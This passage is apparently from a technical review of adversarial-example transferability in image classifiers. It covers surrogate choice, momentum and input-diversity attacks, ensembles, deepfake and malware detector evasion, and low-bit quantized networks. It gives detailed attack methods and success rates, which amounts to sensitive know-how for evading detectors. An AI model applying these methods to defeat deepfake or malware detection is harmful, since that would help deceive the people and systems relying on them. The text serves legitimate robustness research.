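Nearby boundaries would explain transfer, and the data is part of the reason separately trained models have them. Tramèr and colleagues built a perturbation for 3s and 7s without a surrogate model, by moving each digit toward the average image of the other class. A step of L2 length 4 reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network lost less accuracy, falling from 99.9% to 76%. People could still read the digits easily, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

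Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a more general explanation. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst perturbation within the budget. Suppose $y f(x)$ averages 1 on ordinary images and an attacker can lower that average by 3. The feature is useful, but under attack its average is −2, so it indicates the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. Two models trained on similar data therefore tend to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features fools both models.

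The team tested whether such features exist by building a training set that looks mislabeled. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly until a standard network put it in another class, then relabeled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled images.

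| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because every dog in that training set has the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would do worse than chance on ordinary test images. The network must have learned to classify ordinary images from the perturbations, so they contain information about the classes. With random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the perturbation shifted toward the new class.

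Ilyas and colleagues then linked this to transfer by training five network designs on the altered images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that scored higher on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs is a small sample, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas's team cites work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and that a network cannot learn to classify from. Visible and invisible features may also be less distinct than their definitions imply. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones.

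If transfer comes from shared features, it should stop when two models learn different ones. Tramèr's team tested this with a linear and a quadratic model for telling 3s from 7s. Each had over 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The team then marked two center pixels in every digit, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this mark, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and tell the class from the sign of the product. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but no longer with the same perturbations. Changing the signs of the marked pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear one. So two accurate, vulnerable models need not share adversarial examples, though the ImageNet networks did share them without any such change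 to the data.

### Simpler surrogates

Perturbations made on some surrogates transfer better than those made on others, and Demontis and colleagues traced much of the difference to model complexity, meaning how closely a model can fit its training data. A complex model's loss has many small bumps whose positions depend on the training sample, so an attack that climbs one of them produces a perturbation specific to that model. To measure this dependence, the team retrained each surrogate on ten different samples and calculated how much its loss at the same point varied.

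The experiments used MNIST 8s and 9s and compared a strongly and a weakly regularized version of each type of model, where regularization penalizes complexity during training. The surrogates and targets were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker made no queries. Within each type of model, the simpler surrogate transferred better and had a more stable loss. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data worked about as well. The pattern also held for Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, to avoid breaking it. Simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool.

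The evidence covers small models, and the complexity measure can't rank a support vector machine against a neural network. Recent results on larger networks only partly support this explanation. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared surrogates with and without adversarial training, which also makes a network's loss smoother. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained surrogate fooled four standard targets on 76.0% of images on average, compared with 44.0% for a standard ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the same type of surrogate reached 29.1%, compared with 83.9% for a standard ResNet-18, so a smoother loss alone doesn't ensure better transfer. Jiang and Chen point to earlier work in which stronger adversarial training made the surrogate smoother but its gradients less similar to other models'.

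### Where the explanations meet

These explanations describe different parts of the same process. Models trained on similar data learn some of the same fragile features, which gives their gradients a common component and puts their decision boundaries close together. That component makes up a larger share of the gradient when the surrogate is simple or smooth.

Each of these explanations is incomplete. The gradient formula shows how much alignment helps but not what causes it, and an attacker can't calculate the cosine without the target's gradient. Tramèr's measurements show that the models' decision boundaries are close together but don't explain why convolutional networks share so few adversarial directions. The feature theory gives a cause but doesn't predict which features a given design will learn. The complexity account compares versions of one type of model and doesn't cover cases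 like the CIFAR-10 one. Predicting the success rate for a particular surrogate and target still requires testing that pair.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) note in *Contract And Conquer* that ordinary transfer attacks have no guarantee of success, and they prove a guarantee for an attack that also queries the target. The attack trains a surrogate on the target's answers to 300 images near the one under attack, finds an adversarial example for the surrogate and tries it on the target. If that fails, it adds the failed attempt to the training set, searches a smaller region around that attempt and repeats. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how well the surrogate fits the target's answers.

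### Overfitting to the surrogate

More optimization on the surrogate can make transfer worse. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) compared one-step FGSM with an iterative version, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The iterative attack fooled the surrogate every time but transferred less often than the one-step attack. They describe this as overfitting, because the attack settles on a local peak of the surrogate's loss that other models don't have.

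Their remedy is momentum, which ARS-OPT also uses. Here the attack moves by the signs of the accumulated gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) .$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the gradients from earlier steps to keep. Dividing by the L1 norm gives every step's gradient equal weight. Suppose one color value has slopes of 3, −1, 3 and −1 in four successive steps. The plain attack moves it up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With $\mu = 1$ the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so it moves up every time. Slopes that persist along the path are more likely than slopes that flip after one step to reflect something other models share.

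| Attack built on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum takes a few steps to build up. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports that until then, the gradients at different steps have a cosine similarity of nearly zero, so the early moves are close to random.

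Another way to avoid overfitting is to change the image before each gradient calculation. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros in a random position, with probability $p$ at each step. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions no longer fools the surrogate reliably, so the attack has to find one that still works after small shifts and changes of scale. At $p = 1$ the attack fooled other models far more often but the surrogate less often, because every gradient was computed on a changed image. Resizing with padding transferred better than rotating or flipping.

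Jiang and Chen found that input diversity, which later attacks often include by default, can make an attack less successful. They added it to a ten-step momentum attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. It raised average success on the four targets from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was the standard ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the adversarially trained surrogate.

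They suggest a trade-off between bias and variance. Resizing biases the gradient by a similar amount on both surrogates, but it also averages out noise, and the robust surrogate's gradient has little noise to remove. Suppose that resizing halves the noise variance and adds a squared bias of 0.09. The total error of a noisy gradient with a variance of 0.50 then falls to 0.34, while that of a clean gradient with a variance of 0.05 rises to 0.115. Their measurements fit this account, though they present it as a candidate explanation. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and nearly vanished on CIFAR-100.

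In these tests, changing the surrogate from a standard model to a robust one raised success by 32 points, more than twice the gain from input diversity. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) notes that attacks are commonly tested on a single standard ResNet-50 surrogate, although a better choice of surrogate can produce high success rates by itself. A high rate in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of a strong attack than it seems.

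An attacker can also use several surrogates at once. Suppose that all the models' gradients have the same length and that any two have a cosine of $c$. The average of $k$ surrogates' gradients then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

$$\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)c}} .$$

With $c = 0.05$, using four surrogates instead of one raises the cosine from 0.05 to 0.093, because the common part of the gradients adds up while the parts specific to each model mostly cancel.

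Liu and colleagues used the averaged probabilities of four networks to make adversarial examples, then tested them on a fifth network. The untargeted examples fooled it on 94% to 100% of photographs, with a typical change of 17 levels, compared with 23 when they used one surrogate. Dong and colleagues found that averaging the logits worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses.

An ensemble helps less if its members resemble one another more than they resemble the target. In *ARMOR*, Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision transformer that detects fake images, using two convolutional networks as surrogates and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The momentum attack fooled the surrogates on at least 99% of the images but fooled the transformer on only 6.8%. The input-diversity attack fooled the transformer on 3.8%.

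Attackers can narrow that gap by searching for more general perturbations. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the compact code of an image generator instead of the pixels. Perturbations built on ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer of the same type on 71.3% of images in an ordinary classification test, about 22 points more than the best earlier attack. The attack transferred best from VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with an average success rate of 98.4%. The paper attributes this to VGG-16's simpler, more generic features.

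### One chosen label

Ensembles help most with targeted attacks, which almost never transferred from a single surrogate in Liu's tests. The table gives the success rate on each target model for the best single surrogate and for an ensemble of the other four networks.

| Target | Untargeted, best single surrogate | Untargeted, ensemble | Targeted, best single surrogate | Targeted, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
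| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% | 4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% | 3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The targeted ensemble attack changed color values by about 30 levels, compared with 23 for the single-surrogate attack. The larger change doesn't explain the improvement, because enlarging the single-surrogate perturbations didn't help.

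An untargeted attack only has to move an image out of the region where the target model gives the correct label. Liu's team mapped that region for a photograph of an anemone fish, on a plane through the image that contained VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The region's boundaries were nearly the same in all five networks. Just across the boundary in the gradient direction, all three ResNets gave the same wrong label, "orange". Farther from the photograph, the networks disagreed about which label came next, so a perturbation that moves an image well into the "sea lion" region on one network may produce a different label on another.

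The chosen label may also be absent from the directions that the attack explores. On the same plane, each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A one-step attack searches a single line, so it usually missed the chosen label even on the surrogate. The ensemble attack searches over many steps for an image that all four networks give the chosen label. When the team mapped the area around such an image, the held-out network, ResNet-101, also had a region with that label, much smaller than in the other four networks but with almost the same center.

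Making the surrogate slightly robust can also improve targeted transfer, according to earlier work that Jiang and Chen cite. This may be because a slightly robust network relies more on patterns that any accurate model has to learn.

On a deployed service, too, transferred images caused errors more often than they produced the label the attacker chose. Liu's team sent its targeted images to Clarifai, whose training data and labels they didn't know. The team judged that 76% of the images made on the ensemble got labels unrelated to their true content, but only 18% got labels close to the chosen one. For images made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%.

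## Which surrogate works against which target: sixty deepfake detectors and other tests

The five networks in Liu's tests had different designs but the same training data, so the tests couldn't show how much design and training data each contribute to transfer. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied the two separately. A deepfake detector labels a picture of a face as real or manipulated, and the attacker wants it to label a manipulated picture as real.

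### Sixty detectors

The team trained one detector for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The backbones, or network designs, were three convolutional networks and three transformers. Before training on deepfakes, they pretrained each network on either ImageNet or a face recognition task. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of manipulation: swapped faces, reenacted expressions, edited faces or fully synthetic faces. The fifth contained all four. Each of the 60 resulting detectors can serve as a surrogate for the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target.

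The team attacked the same 2,000 manipulated images on every detector, using AutoAttack and CW-EOT with a perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness. CW-EOT is a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that takes 100 steps and, at each step, averages the gradient over ten randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. It is also designed to push the image past the surrogate's decision threshold by a set margin. Both attacks fooled the surrogate itself on more than 99% of images on average. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of the images that the target had classified correctly before the attack, and CW-EOT on 19.5%.

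To isolate the effect of the backbone, Mamede and colleagues grouped surrogate-target pairs that matched in everything else. In one group, for example, the surrogates had face recognition pretraining and swapped-face training data, and the targets had ImageNet pretraining and edited-face training data. Within each group, they subtracted the average success rate of pairs with different backbones from that of pairs with the same backbone, then averaged these differences over all groups. The table gives the results in percentage points.

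| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Deepfake training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| General type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Sharing a backbone helped AutoAttack transfer most, while CW-EOT gained more from shared pretraining and training data. The team suggests that detectors with the same backbone respond similarly to small pixel changes, and that detectors with the same data learn some of the same fragile features. They didn't compare the detectors' gradients, so this explanation is a guess. The random shifts and rotations in CW-EOT, which work much like input diversity, may also contribute to the difference.

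Overlapping training data did not always improve transfer. Under CW-EOT, transfer between detectors trained on all four manipulations and detectors trained only on edited faces was 13% to 14%, compared with 24% to 34% when the second group was trained on only one of the other three manipulations. No group of detectors was consistently a better surrogate than another. For example, adversarial examples made on transformers fooled convolutional networks about as often as the reverse.

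The pretraining result matters in practice because many developers start from the same public networks. An attacker who downloads one of these has a surrogate that shares the target's pretraining, even if the developer keeps the deepfake training data secret.

Each detector comes from a single training run, so the study can't show how much transfer varies by chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) gives an idea of how large that variation can be. It trained 102 copies of one network design on CIFAR-10, used two as surrogates and attacked the other 100. For about a fifth of the adversarial examples, success depended on which of the two surrogates had produced them.

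### The best of many surrogates

An average success rate over surrogates can hide how vulnerable a target is. Suppose ten surrogates each fool the target on 10% of images, so the average is 10%. If they all succeed on the same images, the other 90% are safe from all ten. If each succeeds on a different tenth of the images, every image has at least one perturbation that works.

Mamede and colleagues therefore also calculated an "oracle" rate, which counts an image as a success if any of the available perturbations fools the target. With all 59 surrogates and both attacks, which give 118 perturbations per image, the oracle rate averaged 96.4%. It was 63.1% for the most resistant detector.

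A stricter version excluded surrogates that shared the target's backbone or were trained on all of the target's deepfake data. That left 30 surrogates for a target trained on one kind of manipulation and 40 for a target trained on all four. With these surrogates, the oracle rate was 29.7% for AutoAttack, 62.6% for CW-EOT and 64.5% for the two together. The stricter version still allowed shared pretraining, which helped CW-EOT most, so it doesn't represent an attacker whose surrogates have nothing in common with the target.

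To reach these rates, an attacker would have to try up to 118 versions of an image on the target and read its decisions, or have some other way to pick the version that works. The oracle rate is an upper limit for this set of surrogates and attacks, while the average applies to an attacker who picks one surrogate at random and submits once. An attacker who guesses the target's backbone correctly falls somewhere between the two, since same-backbone pairs averaged 21% to 32% with AutoAttack.

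The detectors were also fairly weak. Their average AUC was 75% on a mixture of all four manipulations. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random manipulated image as more suspicious than a random real one. Some of the successful attacks may therefore involve images that the target had only just classified correctly.

### Do robust models make better surrogates?

All 60 detectors had ordinary training. Two other studies examined whether an attacker should use a surrogate with adversarial training, and their results seem to conflict.

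In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet with changes of up to 2/255. For the transfer tests, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each with and without adversarial training. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged over progressively brighter copies of the image, and allowed changes of up to 16/255. Examples from adversarially trained surrogates were more effective against both kinds of target. They reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets to 13.2%, compared with 48.1% for examples from standard surrogates, and the accuracy of standard targets to 26.6%, compared with 32.9%.

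In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ran nine attacks against a much larger collection of public models. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates against the other defended models. A surrogate's robustness did not reliably predict its success against those models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation coefficient between robustness and success was between −0.5 and 0.5.

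These two results concern different comparisons. Awad's team compared models with and without a defense, while the correlation compares defended models with one another. Ten surrogates are also too few to rule out a relationship, since a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9.

Fenaux and colleagues also compared defended with undefended surrogates, which allows a more direct check. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost. The ranges cover the losses from the least robust, median and most robust defended surrogates, each averaged over the nine attacks.

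| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended against undefended | 45.4 | 33.2 | 71.4 |
| Defended against undefended | 51.7 | 5.4–8.2 | 14.7–22.2 |
| Undefended against defended | 16.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Defended against defended | 51.2 | 3.4–4.4 | 7.2–9.0 |

In each study, defended surrogates worked better against defended targets. Against undefended targets, Awad's robust surrogates were slightly better, while Fenaux's were far worse.

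The budgets probably explain much of this. Awad's attack could change each color value by eight times the amount the surrogate was trained to resist. Fenaux's models came from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests ImageNet models at 4/255 and CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and the attacks used the same limits. At those limits, an attack often fails even on the surrogate. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD with full access to a robust ResNet-50's weights fooled it on 32.2% of images at 4/255 and on 88.2% at 16/255. Average transfer between four robust classifiers rose from 5.8% to 37.2%.

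One of Fenaux's nine attacks, LGV, fits this explanation. It first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which the team thinks may weaken the surrogate's defense. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 89.5 points, almost as much as the 92.5 points with undefended surrogates.

Transfer also depends on how strongly the surrogate was adversarially trained. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found that untargeted transfer improved slightly with very mild adversarial training, then declined as the training became stronger. Targeted transfer gained much more, and *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) used such slightly robust networks to build targeted attacks. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes the rise and fall to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. A correlation coefficient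 measures a linear trend, so it can miss this pattern.

So the main results don't conflict, and the remaining disagreement is about undefended targets. Settling it would require testing the same surrogates and targets at several budgets. A surrogate's similarity in design to the target can also matter more than its robustness. Awad and colleagues reduced an undefended DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy using a standard DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, but only to 12.0% using a robust one. The standard surrogate also did better in their EfficientNet and vision transformer pairs.

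Knowing whether the target has a defense is therefore useful to an attacker, but keeping this secret protects the target very little. Fenaux and colleagues modeled the choice as a game in which each side picks a defended or undefended model. For one ImageNet attack, the target's best strategy under secrecy was to deploy an undefended model 21.5% of the time, which reduced its expected error rate from 36.4% to 36.1%. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, secrecy never lowered the error rate by more than about one percentage point.

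### What a budget of 16/255 measures

The usual transfer test at 16/255 is untargeted. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that this test overstates transfer, because changes that large may damage the image enough to confuse any model. It repeated the test under stricter conditions, on 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attack. The table gives average success with the usual ResNet-50 surrogate on three standard targets (a modern convolutional network and two transformers).

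| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

The last four attacks were designed to transfer. BFA targets features inside the network, AWT adjusts the surrogate's weights, MEF searches for flat regions of the loss, and OPS averages over many random changes to the input. At 4/255 their success rates fell by at least four-fifths, and BFA dropped from second place to fourth.

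The drop shows that the success rate at 16/255 is a poor guide to the rate for smaller changes, but it doesn't prove that general damage to the image caused the successes. PGD had the same limit of 16/255 and succeeded on only 6.2% of images, so changes of that size aren't enough by themselves to fool every model. Random noise with the same L-infinity and L2 norms as each attack would test the effect of general damage more directly.

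Targeted transfer was near zero partly because the attacks ran for only ten steps. Some often failed even on the surrogate, where AWT produced the chosen label on 13.6% of images and BFA on 27.0%. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs targeted attacks for 300 steps. At 16/255, its best targeted attack, which learns which image transformations to combine, produced the chosen label on 84.3% of images on a Swin Transformer and 41.5% on another vision transformer.

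Some transfer remains high at 4/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also tested purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches a classifier. PGD perturbations built through one fast purifier got past eight others on 58% to 96% of images, though the attacker had the exact classifier and lacked only the target purifier. Success also depended on the surrogate. Against DiffPure, a purifier based on an image generator, attacks built through the fast purifier succeeded 63.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% for those built through a simple blurring filter.

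### One step against ten on malware

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared FGSM with ten-step PGD on a malware detector. The target was a random forest, in which 200 decision trees vote on how to classify a program file from 30 measurements, such as file size and the number of imported functions. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's answers. The team rescaled each measurement to a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.15 allows a change of 0.15 standard deviations.

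FGSM had a higher success rate than PGD at all eight budgets. Its highest rate was 52.9%, compared with 45.2% for PGD, and it averaged 36.6%, compared with 30.7% for PGD. The team attributes the difference to PGD overfitting to the surrogate.

If so, PGD should succeed more often than FGSM on the surrogate and less often on the forest. The momentum tests on Inception-v3 showed this pattern, as did the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where iterative FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images and one-step FGSM on 54.6%. The malware paper doesn't list success rates on the surrogate, but they can be calculated from its "transferability score", which is success on the target divided by success on the surrogate. At a budget of 0.15, FGSM has a target success rate of 0.529 and a score of 0.802, which gives 0.66 on the surrogate. PGD has a target success rate of 0.437 and a score of 0.663, which also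 gives 0.66.

The calculation gives a success rate on the surrogate of 0.66 for both attacks at every budget. If this is right, PGD had no advantage on the surrogate, so there is no sign of overfitting. But the paper also says that success on the surrogate rises with the budget, which contradicts a constant 0.66. The team may have divided by the same number throughout, in which case the scores can't be used to test the overfitting explanation.

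Part of FGSM's lead comes from its larger perturbations. FGSM moves every measurement by the full budget, while PGD can move one up and then back down. PGD's perturbations were on average 21% shorter in the L2 norm, although both attacks had the same L-infinity limit. At equal L2 length, estimated by interpolating between the reported budgets, FGSM's lead falls from about 6 points to about 3. Overfitting could explain the rest, but so could chance, since the experiment used one surrogate and one forest. The team's significance tests compare eight budgets on the same pair of models, so they don't show that the result would hold for another pair.

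The success rates also include errors that the forest made without any attack. It misclassified 11.8% of unaltered files, so the attack added only about 7 points to FGSM's reported success of 18.9% at the smallest budget. The team altered the measurements rather than the files, and didn't check whether a working program could have the altered values.

### Comparing transfer rates

One result can produce very different success rates. In the tests by Awad and colleagues, robust targets had an average accuracy of 64.3% before the attack and 13.2% after attacks from robust surrogates. That is an error rate of 87%, a loss of 51 points, or a success rate of about 80% on the images that the targets had classified correctly. The studies use different versions of this figure:

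| Study | Budget | What the main figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mamede and colleagues | 8/255 | errors on images the target had right before the attack |
| Awad and colleagues | 16/255 | accuracy that remains on all images |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 4/255 or 8/255 | errors on all images, with the rate before the attack listed separately |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | 4/255 or 16/255 | errors on images that all models had right |
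| Alevcan and colleagues | 0.01–0.20 standard deviations | errors on all test files |

Interpreting a transfer rate requires knowing the target's accuracy before the attack and which inputs count. For a robust target, the white-box success rate is useful too, because a transfer rate of 8% means something different when an attacker who has the model's weights succeeds on 42% of images than when they succeed on all of them.

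Studies should report the typical L2 length of the perturbations along with the budget, as the malware tests show. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing several budgets, because a model's measured robustness can shift considerably as the budget changes. The number of steps and the success rate on the surrogate let readers tell whether a low transfer rate means that the attack failed to transfer or that it never worked.

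A test report should also describe what the surrogate and target share, including backbone, pretraining, training data and any defense. It should give the number of surrogates and of attempts per image. Against the deepfake detectors, the same attacks had average success rates of 7% and 20% with one attempt, and 96% with the best of 118.

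## Full-precision networks and their low-bit versions

A developer who puts a public model on a phone may keep its design and training data and only lower the precision of its numbers, typically from 32 bits to 8 or fewer. An attacker can download the 32-bit original and use it to build adversarial examples. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how well such examples transfer to the low-bit version.

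### Rounding and the straight-through estimator

Quantization moves each number to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. For a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and a bit width of $n$, a common formula is

$$Q(x, n) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^n - 1)\,x\right)}{2^n - 1} .$$

With 2 bits the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and with 8 bits there are 256 levels. If $s$ is the spacing between levels, the same rule can be written as $s \cdot \mathrm{round}(x/s)$. A developer can quantize only the weights, or also the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next.

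Suppose the levels are 0.25 apart and an activation is 0.30, which rounds to 0.25. If an attack raises it to 0.36, it still rounds to 0.25, and the next layer receives the same value as before. Raising it to 0.38 makes it round to 0.50, so a change of 0.08 becomes a change of 0.25. Values that round to the same level form a bucket, and the edge between these two buckets is at 0.375.

Rounding is a staircase function, with zero slope between its jumps. Backpropagation multiplies slopes layer by layer, so a single rounding operation would make the whole gradient zero. The straight-through estimator avoids this by rounding on the forward pass and treating the slope of rounding as 1 on the backward pass. Quantization-aware training and white-box attacks on quantized networks both rely on this method.

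The estimated gradient predicts changes in the loss poorly over short distances and better over long ones. If the loss rises by 2 for every unit of the rounded activation, the estimator predicts a rise of 0.12 when the activation moves from 0.30 to 0.36, but the loss doesn't change. For a move from 0.30 to 0.38, it predicts a rise of 0.16, but the loss rises by 0.50. For a move from 0.30 to 0.80, the predicted and actual rises are both 1.0.

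### When tiny probes fail

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, trained separate convolutional networks at 32, 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In the low-bit networks, they quantized either the weights alone or both weights and activations, and left the first and last layers at full precision.

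They first attacked each network directly. Two of their attacks, ZOO and SPSA, are score-based. ZOO estimates the slope for one color value at a time, while SPSA changes all the values at once in random directions and averages the results. The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks with quantized weights and activations.

| Attack | 32-bit | 1-bit | 2-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
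| None | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| FGSM | 12% | 66% | 19% | 18% |
| Iterative FGSM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 73% |

ZOO broke the 32-bit network completely but did little to the 2-bit one, which every other attack in the table defeated. The staircase makes ZOO's slope estimates unreliable. Suppose ZOO's probe moves an activation by 0.001 in each direction. At 0.30, both probes give the same output, so the estimated slope is 0. At 0.3745, the two probes fall in different buckets, and the estimate is 0.25/0.002, or 125. The staircase's average slope is 1, so neither estimate is useful. SPSA used larger probes, of 0.01 per color value, and averaged many of them, which smooths out the steps.

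This is gradient masking, and it comes from quantizing the activations. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the weights, ZOO reduced accuracy to zero at every bit width, because the network's output still varied smoothly with the image. Another sign of masking is that iterative FGSM, with full access to the weights, left the 1-bit network at 66% accuracy, while SPSA, which uses only the network's output scores, left it at 16% under the same budget.

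ZOO's successful perturbations on the 2-bit network had an average L2 length of 0.13, compared with 0.60 for Carlini–Wagner. Bernhard's team takes this as a sign that ZOO estimates the true gradient better when it works. A simpler explanation is that the average covers only successes, and ZOO succeeded on few images, probably the ones closest to the decision boundary.

### From 32 bits to fewer

The team then built adversarial examples on the 32-bit network and tested whether they transferred to the quantized ones. The table again shows the remaining accuracy with quantized weights and activations. The budget for FGSM, iterative FGSM and SPSA was 0.03, or about 8/255.

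| Attack on the 32-bit network | CIFAR-10, 1-bit | CIFAR-10, 2-bit | CIFAR-10, 4-bit | SVHN, 1-bit | SVHN, 2-bit | SVHN, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 87% | 88% | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| FGSM | 58% | 41% | 40% | 63% | 54% | 53% |
| Iterative FGSM | 64% | 32% | 26% | 71% | 54% | 53% |
| SPSA | 64% | 28% | 23% | 64% | 40% | 43% |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 64% | 38% | 32% | 59% | 26% | 23% |
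| ZOO | 77% | 84% | 83% | 86% | 91% | 92% |

Transfer is poor compared with the white-box results, as Bernhard and colleagues say, but one attack still cuts a 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 26%. In absolute terms, transfer is poor only for the 1-bit networks and the ZOO examples.

The high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack continues past the point of misclassification until the wrong label's logit leads by a chosen margin, $\kappa$, which puts the image deeper inside that label's region. The team tried margins from 5 to 25 and reported the best result. The attack transferred far better than iterative FGSM on SVHN but slightly worse on CIFAR-10. It could also change individual color values more than the other attacks, which were limited to 0.03. Its largest change to any color value averaged 0.07 on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on SVHN.

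The margin also affects transfer between full-precision networks. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained full-precision copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Carlini–Wagner examples transferred between copies 3.9% of the time with no margin and 82.9% of the time with a margin of 30, while the average L2 length of the perturbation rose from 0.18 to 0.99. For copies trained with a different optimizer, Adam, the same margin needed a length of only 0.27, and 25.1% of examples transferred. A margin in logits therefore means little without the length of the perturbation, because networks differ in the size of their logits.

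Transfer from the low-bit networks to the full-precision one depended heavily on the surrogate. Iterative FGSM examples from the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network cut the 32-bit network's accuracy to 30%, while those from the 1-bit network left it at 88%, almost unchanged. Iterative FGSM had mostly failed on the 1-bit network, so few of its examples were adversarial to begin with. SPSA had succeeded on that network, but its examples still left the 32-bit network at 81%.

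### Quantization shift and gradient misalignment

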